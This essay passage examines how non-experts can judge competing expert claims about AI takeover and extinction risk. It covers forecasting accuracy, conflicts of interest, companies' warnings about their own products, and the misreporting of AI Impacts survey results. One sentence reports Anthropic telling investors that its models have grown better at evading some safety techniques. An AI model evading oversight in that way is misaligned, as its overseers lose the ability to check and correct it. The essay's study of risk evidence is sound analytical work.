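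Dismissing a whole profession for speaking outside its expertise might not change much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Those early forecasts were about AI's progress and effects, though, and the professions might disagree more about an AI takeover.

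### Forecasts that anyone can check

Some claims about AI have public tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone can compare a forecast of next year's top score with the actual score. Machine-checked proofs provide a stronger test, because a program verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Someone who couldn't tell a good proof in number theory from a bad one can still see that the checker accepted it, although it takes a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people wanted. The claim that a future system would seize control has no such test before the event.

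The newest scoring, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), covers 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so this is not a neutral audit. But Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress, and other scorings mostly reached similar conclusions.

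The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that this would happen that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. A superforecaster interviewed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* had said that the question didn't feel harder than others, which suggests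 that forecasters may get little warning of their largest errors.

The longest of these records comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The organizers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Across four AI questions, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, so they were not simply people who expect all technology to move slowly. Superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

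Two LEAP surveys produced forecasts that were out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the first, which was about a programming benchmark. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the second, which was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that AI completes 80% of the time.

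Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. They expected fast progress and mostly feared its consequences. Their median forecasts were close to the actual scores on four of five AI benchmarks.

| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2022 | Chance of the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | Happened | Forecasting Research Institute |
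| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.3% | Happened | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | Score on hard programming problems by 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Todd |
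| Epoch AI's 421 | Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI's 421 | Score on a cybersecurity benchmark in 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI's 421 | Annualized revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |

The 421 forecasters did less well at predicting AI's effects on the world. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

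### Whether good forecasts earn trust about catastrophe

People who forecast AI capabilities more accurately have so far not leaned towards either side on catastrophe, as they should if that accuracy indicated good judgment about it. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected this to happen later.

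People can agree about next year's benchmark scores while disagreeing about what follows. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, two forecasters with very different timelines. A major reason is that they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI. If both sides of a dispute expect the same score, its likelihood ratio is near 1, so a novice who sees that score has no reason to prefer either side.

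The experts in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions. The AI results may give a novice little reason to favor the concerned side in the later study, where the concerned participants were all domain experts and the skeptics were mainly superforecasters. The four outcomes are closely related and could reflect a single surprise about how fast AI would improve. As in Huang's model, one lucky guess can make someone with a short record look like an expert. AI forecasters also read one another's work, so even a longer record may not reliably show which of them are experts.

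Superforecasters became known for predicting geopolitical events, but their skill did not transfer to AI, where they underestimated progress. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but also underestimate AI progress. Going from predicting benchmark scores to predicting whether a future system would seize control is a bigger step than going from elections to benchmark scores, because it means predicting the behavior of a kind of system that nobody has yet observed.

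Indirect calibration doesn't solve this problem either. Reactors wouldn't work if the physics that engineers rely on were badly wrong, but today's chatbots work equally well whether Hinton or LeCun is right about the future. Safety researchers did help to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Its success is evidence that these researchers understand something about steering present systems, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that could outwit the people who rate them.

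The takeover question is therefore close to being a cognitive island, with a risk of runaway echo chambers on both sides. Even a diligent, unbiased person who finds the arguments for expecting a takeover convincing will tend to see the people who make them as unusually clear-sighted and trust them on the next point as well. Someone just as careful who finds the arguments far-fetched will tend to trust the skeptics in the same way.

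Forecasters with a good record on AI capabilities can still give a novice good reason to revise their estimate of the risk, because the risk depends partly on how fast AI advances. A novice might accept the LEAP experts' median figures, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and assume that progress will be one or the other. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the forecasters persuade the novice that the chance of rapid progress is 60%, the risk rises to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. The novice has trusted the forecasters only about the speed of progress, and their record doesn't support the 10% figure.

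The concerned and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study also looked for cruxes, meaning claims where a change of mind would also change a person's conclusion. They wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030, which could have given outsiders a public test of the two positions. They estimated that one of the best cruxes they found would close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them.

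## Signs of dishonesty and conflicts of interest

Nobody's forecasts can yet show who is right about an AI takeover, so non-specialists may look for signs that one side is misleading them. Honest scientists say what they believe without misleading people, but they can still be wrong or have a stake in the answer. Suppose a geologist owns shares in a mining company and tells a newspaper that its new site is rich in copper. If she believes this and mentions her shares, she is honest, although she isn't impartial and the site may hold no copper. If she thinks the site is worthless and wants a good price for her shares, she is dishonest, even if miners later find copper there.

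A stake in the outcome can also distort a sincere opinion. Goldman mentions expert witnesses who regularly testify for the defense in a certain kind of lawsuit. Their reputation depends on testifying strongly, which can affect what they honestly think of a case. A conflict of interest is better evidence of bias than of lying, though Anderson counts it against a scientist's honesty. Concealing an interest is worse. Critics accused the organizer of a 2020 letter on the origin of COVID-19 of doing this.

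### How much a sponsor affects the results

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from medicine. Most researchers who publish clinical trials declare who paid for them, so others can sort the trials by sponsor and compare the results. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that hundreds of studies have done this since the mid-1990s. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

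The review gives its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that the outcome was 27% more common in company-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
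| Adequate blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second. On other standard checks, such as how patients were assigned to treatments, they found no difference between the two groups of studies. An expert who checked only the methods would have found the company-sponsored trials no worse, and might even have preferred them for their blinding. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checks miss. For instance, a company can test its drug against a weak competitor in an otherwise sound trial.

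Companies prefer to sponsor studies of promising products, which may explain some of the gap, but that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies agreed less often with the studies' own results.

The effect is large enough to matter but too small to justify ignoring company research. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favorable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of the independent trials would then be favorable, and a novice who read one of these could be 80% confident that the drug works. Company trials would be favorable 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time. In the worst case, all of the extra favorable results would come from drugs that don't work, 47% of which would get favorable results. A favorable company trial would then leave the novice 63% confident (80 out of 127), still more than the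 50% they started with.

The size of the effect of industry funding varies between comparisons. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among 409 highly cited trials with at least some industry funding, 92% of those funded only by industry favored the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. A novice can't assume that these figures apply to another field, and research on AI catastrophe has no large set of similar studies from which to calculate its own.

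Funding statements also leave out interests that aren't financial. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe a few physicists who disputed one scientific finding after another. One of them, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, directed a research program for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and helped to found an institute that disputed climate science. He also wrote the letter that went out with the Oregon Petition. Oreskes and Conway argue that these physicists' main motive was political, because they saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

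### When every expert has a stake

Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, uses the term "strategic expertise" for situations with the following features:

- the expert knows much more than the listener about the subject, and both of them know it;
- the expert's interests differ from the listener's;
- the difference gives the listener some reason not to trust the expert completely.

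People normally believe a stranger who gives them directions, partly because the stranger has nothing to gain by misleading them. Guerrero argues that this default doesn't extend to strategic expertise, where the expert may have something to gain and knows that the listener can't check. A mechanic who recommends a repair and a scientist who wants a grant can both be in this position. Even when the expert tells the truth, the listener doesn't gain knowledge from the expert's word alone, because they could easily have been told something false. The listener needs a separate reason to trust the expert.

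Learning about an expert's interests may not help a listener judge the expert's honesty. If somebody pays an expert to make a claim and would want the public to believe it whether or not it was true, the listener should give the testimony no weight. But Guerrero points out that almost all experts have interests of some kind, such as making a name for themselves. Patients already know that a surgeon earns money from operations, so they learn nothing new from a disclosure form.

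Conflicts of interest on two sides of a dispute cancel out only if they distort opinion equally. A common objection to the honesty test is that oil companies pay some of the people who doubt global warming, but climate scientists also need grants and want prestige. However, an interest biases someone towards an answer only if that answer benefits them more than the others would. A grant that a scientist keeps whatever they find creates less bias than a fee for a particular finding, and a scientist who proved that warming had a natural cause would become famous. Goldman accepts that opposing experts often both have compromising interests, but thinks a novice can still use any sizable difference between them.

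The objection is stronger against a whole field, because research on a danger attracts more money when the danger seems serious. In response, Guerrero suggests looking for agreement among experts with different incentives. The national academies that endorsed the theory of global warming, for example, represent many sciences that compete with climate science for money. Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts and their records, from which a court or newspaper could draw names at random instead of picking experts who suit its purposes.

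Incentives can sometimes be changed. Guerrero describes how the Chinese officials responsible for protecting an airline's computers from the millennium bug were on one of its planes when the year 2000 began. AI executives would die in a human extinction too, but they stand to become very rich if nothing goes wrong, and nobody could penalize them afterwards for misjudging the danger.

### Misconduct and false accusations

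Official findings of misconduct are strong evidence against a scientist, but their absence means little. Guerrero notes that professional bodies punish only the most flagrant offenses, and that public information about most experts is patchy and often comes from the experts themselves. Guerrero would also include milder offenses in the record, such as claiming expertise outside one's field or offering opinions for hire. An apparent offense can have an innocent explanation. A co-author may have faked the data, and a scientist who advises on several subjects may have studied them all.

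These records are of little use for judging AI companies. The Office of Research Integrity covers only health research, and no journal can retract a report that a company publishes on its own website. Novices can still check whether a company has kept its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, holds this against the company. But a company's leaders can break a promise because they have honestly changed their minds. They are dishonest if they never meant to keep it or if they hide the change. Anyone can compare the dated versions of a policy and check whether the company announced the changes, but this won't show what its leaders intended when they made the promise.

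When a scientist's account of an opponent doesn't match what the opponent wrote, the mismatch may be innocent. The opponent may have since changed position, or the scientist may have been answering someone else on the same side. Misreporting what experts in general believe is a related fault, and surveys can expose it. Accusations of dishonesty are harder to check because readers can't observe motives. A financial interest alone doesn't show that an opponent lied, and a false accusation of lying counts against the accuser.

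### Who pays whom in the dispute over AI

Employees of AI companies often hold shares, which strict regulation could make less valuable. Their stakes can be very large. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. But the shares don't give employees a clear reason to deny the danger, because a frightening technology may also look profitable.

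Many AI safety organizations depend on a few donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses. METR, which measures AI time horizons, has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Many safety researchers also have friends and partners who work at AI companies, though the people Transformer interviewed thought colleagues generally handled these ties in good faith.

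A safety organization that decided the danger was slight might lose its donors. Unlike a drug company, which profits from a good trial, the donors don't profit if the public believes in the danger. They probably chose researchers who were already worried more often than they changed anyone's mind. If so, the researchers didn't sell their opinions, but it also means that ten organizations with the same donor provide less evidence than ten with separate funding. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who think that most people in AI safety are sincere and may, for that reason, read too much into signs of "rogue" behavior.

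Skeptics also have interests at stake. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for most of the years when he dismissed the fear of extinction, and Meta would have had to obey any rules that resulted from it. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. But Hinton's departure doesn't show that he is right, and LeCun may have held the same views before Meta hired him.

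### When a company warns about its own product

People seldom tell lies that hurt them, so a statement against the speaker's interest usually deserves extra trust. Suppose a company that believed in a danger would warn the public 60% of the time. If warnings drove customers away, a company that didn't believe in the danger might warn only 5% of the time. A warning would then be good evidence of sincerity, because a company that believed in the danger would be 12 times as likely to give one. If warnings impressed customers, a company that didn't believe in the danger might warn 50% of the time, and the company that did would be only 1.2 times as likely to warn.

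In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company spent about 94 pages of its prospectus on risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. US law requires companies to describe the main risks to investors, who can sue over omissions, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. The warning may therefore reflect legal caution more than candor. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everybody else.

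Those who see such warnings as advertising offer several motives. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three:

- making the product sound powerful;
- distracting the public from present harms such as plagiarism;
- getting governments to ban everyone except a few large companies.

Alexander rejects all three. He argues that experts with no company ties are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be very foolish. The point about earlier warnings is the most useful to a novice, because anyone can check the dates. People who held a view before it could make them money did not invent it for the money, although they may have profited from it since.

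Transformer offers another version, in which companies present themselves as the responsible developers who must build a dangerous technology before somebody worse does. The danger may still be real, and the companies' leaders may believe in it, even if they use the warnings to sell their companies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down the danger of extinction in its prospectus and tried to sound like a normal company. The prospectus would be a good place to emphasize that danger if fear attracted investors, so this counts against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch to them. Anthropic might still use the warnings to recruit staff or influence governments. Mowshowitz also reports that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about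 this while presenting it to investors as an advantage. The flotation was the largest ever, so the warnings can't have frightened investors very much.

Specific admissions are better evidence of sincerity than general ones. A company that says AI might end humanity can make its own product seem powerful. The benefit to Anthropic is less clear when it tells investors, as Nolan reports, that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques and that its ability to measure how well they share human values may decline. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect bad news to help sell its products.

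Actions that cost money are even better evidence of a belief, if they follow from it. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned investors that its views on safety could bring a political backlash. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up business over some principles, but these were about how people use AI, not about AI escaping control. Abandoning its promise to pause suggests that the company doesn't sincerely fear catastrophe, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that did might still refuse to pause alone if it expected its rivals to carry on.

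Employees who resign give up more than a company does when it issues a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture broken, according to Digital Market Reports. These departures are good evidence that both men meant what they said. To judge how much they gave up, a non-specialist would want to know whether they kept their shares and what work they found next. Resignations are a poor guide to what insiders in general believe, because colleagues who aren't worried have no reason to leave and make the news.

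The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a wide range of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors while racing to build the technology it warns about. Some signers have their own interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Others run safety groups that rely on donations. The Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the Center's newsletter that it had led the statement. The Center probably wasn't trying to hide its role, since the statement's web page gives the Center's email addresses.

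Safety campaigners signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, and no single interest explains why both did. Their agreement therefore carries more weight than the same number of signatures from people who share a donor or employer. But they agreed about Anthropic's conduct, which people can do whether or not they expect an AI catastrophe.

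## Misstating what experts believe about AI extinction

Both sides in the dispute over AI appeal to what experts think, and a non-specialist can check whether they report it correctly. Perhaps nobody has the expertise to judge whether AI could cause human extinction, but anyone can find out in a few minutes how many researchers in a survey said it could, because the questions and answers are online. This makes a claim about a survey exoteric in Goldman's terms, even when the experts' subject is esoteric.

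People misstate expert opinion in four main ways:

- they give a false figure, such as "5% of researchers are worried" when 5% was the probability that a typical researcher gave;
- they give a true figure without the context that settles its meaning, such as an average that a few very high answers have pulled up;
- they treat an unrepresentative sample as the whole field, such as the audience at a talk on AI risk;
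- they offer a list of eminent names as a consensus.

A list of signatures shows that the signers hold a view and, if they are eminent, that it isn't a fringe view. It can't show what share of a field agrees, because nobody counts the people who read the statement and decided not to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) calls its signers a "historic coalition of experts", which is a fair description of a list. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, but a reader would need to know how many people those companies employ to work out what share signed. The statement asks the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, and it doesn't mention extinction.

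*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and claims a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is a significant threat. Much of its support consists of names, including the signers of the 2023 statement and Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. It then correctly reports a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Some of the other 62% may also think the threat is significant, but the figure doesn't establish a consensus.

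Collections of famous people's estimates, like signature lists, are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. Reporters choose people who are prominent or whose numbers are striking. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10% to 20% for Hinton, who says that anyone offering such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

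### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known survey evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Of these, 2,778 (about 15%) took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) followed in October 2025.

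AI Impacts asked nearly all respondents two questions about such outcomes. For the first, they had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they had to give the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second question had three versions, and each respondent was randomly shown one.

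| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad effects, if machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

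The median is the middle answer, so half of the respondents gave that figure or more. The means are much higher because a minority gave very high answers. For the first version in the table, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a large gap between two versions comes from the wording. In the first two versions, the median for disaster from losing control of AI was twice the median for disaster from AI advances in general, as it had been in 2022. This is odd because loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Researchers who answer like this have a rough sense that the risk isn't negligible, and the difference between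 5% and 10% means little.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each version of the extinction question has far fewer answers than the survey had respondents because the questions were randomly assigned. Some readers have wrongly taken the low counts to mean that only a handful of people answered the questions on extinction. Respondents rarely skipped a question they saw, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Even if the 5% who did not finish had been the least concerned, the median answers would still have been 5%.

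The low response rate is a bigger problem. Roughly 1,560 people gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is about 8% of the 20,000 AI Impacts wrote to. Any broader conclusion about the field depends on whether the people who didn't reply think like those who did. AI Impacts tried to make this more likely by describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents and sending many reminders.

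AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was again 5%. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their view of it, so worried researchers rushing to take part can't explain the median. It is harder to rule out that people who find the subject silly declined to take part. AI Impacts thinks few did, but the evidence is weak. In 2024 it let people who declined give a reason. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to what they expected such research to lead to.

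Other differences in who responded seem to matter less. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and gave less extreme answers, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so a sample with a proportionate share of them might have been slightly more worried.

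These figures are out of date. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but on October 31, 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon", and in November 2026 Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark for expert opinion. Someone who writes that AI researchers "believe" there is a 5% chance is reporting what a sample of them said before most of the recent progress in AI.

### Dietterich's objection to the questions

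In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey. He read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already expect doom. In some, respondents must assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion, and that AI Impacts should have asked for a careful analysis of each risk instead of concentrating on how much to worry.

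The assumption about superior machines limits what anyone can conclude from the 38% in the table. A researcher who thinks such machines will never exist might give 10% on that assumption and close to 0% without it. But the three versions of the other question don't include the assumption, and their medians were at least as high. AI Impacts also replies that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

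Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. AI Impacts accepts part of this criticism. It doesn't know how respondents split the probability between literal extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some of their written comments suggest that extinction got the smaller share. So "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates what respondents said, though AI Impacts' own papers sometimes shorten the result in the same way.

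Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't invited researchers from the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. They have no comparable finding about the ethicists, who might have given lower figures for extinction and higher ones for present harms.

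Critics also noticed that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and other funders who worry about AI catastrophe. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that such funding has been easy to get, so she had little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The published question wording and data are a better safeguard than her assurance, because critics can check them for slant themselves.

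Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts largely agrees. It calls the answers rough guesses, useful mainly because people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The survey may not help much in estimating how likely extinction is, since agreement among experts is not always evidence of truth. It is much better evidence of what researchers think, and a reader needs only that to catch someone misreporting their views.

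### How population and wording change the numbers

Adding respondents to a survey doesn't correct a bias in who replies. With 2,704 answers, chance alone would rarely shift a figure like 38% by more than two percentage points, so a larger sample would improve it very little. A survey that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025 had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' but a response rate of only 4%. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues also left out about 20% of completed questionnaires and didn't report any attempt to measure bias from people who hadn't replied. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison because it runs a rival survey, but anyone can check a response rate. The two surveys used different questions, so neither can confirm or refute the other's figures.

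Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk, more than 12 times as high. With only 15 specialists, though, the margin of error on their median ran from 1.9% to 14%.

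Wording can matter even more. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, two groups of college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million. One group had first seen the odds of unlikely events, such as dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, nobody else has found so large an effect, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who haven't. But even a much smaller effect would be a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

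Misstatements of survey results often change both who was asked and what they were asked. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. It would be wrong to report the 25% as AI researchers' view or as the probability of extinction from AI. The respondents had chosen their careers partly because they thought the danger was serious, and the results include only those who agreed to let the organizers share their answers. The organizers didn't specify that AI had to be the cause, and one respondent was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a social collapse. Another gave extinction less than 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad.

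Audiences can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used nearly the same question as AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the kind of people who attend such events, but also to a change in wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and the two years of progress between the surveys.

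| Who answered | Number | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Existential risk specialists, 2022 | 15 | The same | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety and existential risk leaders, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
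| Audience at a Harvard event | Not comparable | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | In the 40–60% range |

Survey questions about policy also can't substitute for questions about probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38% said faster progress would. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the two surveys asked different questions, and someone can want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

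### Tracing claims to their source

The claim that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction comes from the 2022 survey. The version of the question about human inability to control AI had a median answer of 10%, so at least half of those who answered it gave 10% or more. But only 162 people answered it, so chance could shift that share by about eight points either way. The other version that year had a median of 5%. On the question about long-run effects, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that share fell to 38% in 2023. "About half" is defensible for 2022 if the claim is changed to "at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment". For 2023 it holds for only one of the four wordings, and anyone who quotes that one alone has picked the most alarming.

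DailyAI quoted AI Impacts' own summary, which was that "about a third to a half give over 10%, across four questions". The summary is good except for the word "over", where the paper's abstract has "at least a 10% chance". The difference matters because people favor round numbers, so many respondents probably answered exactly 10%.

Another mistake is to claim that only about 5% of AI researchers are concerned, which confuses a probability with a share of people. If 100 researchers each give a 5% chance of extinction, the median is 5% and all 100 see some danger. If five are certain of extinction and the other 95 rule it out, only 5% are concerned, but the median is 0%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the share who see a real possibility of disaster is more than ten times what the claim suggests.

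BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* misread the survey differently, reporting that over 1,500 researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. About that many gave *at least* 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and roughly one in ten of all respondents gave 25% or more. The article also left out the more than 1,100 people who gave less than 5%.

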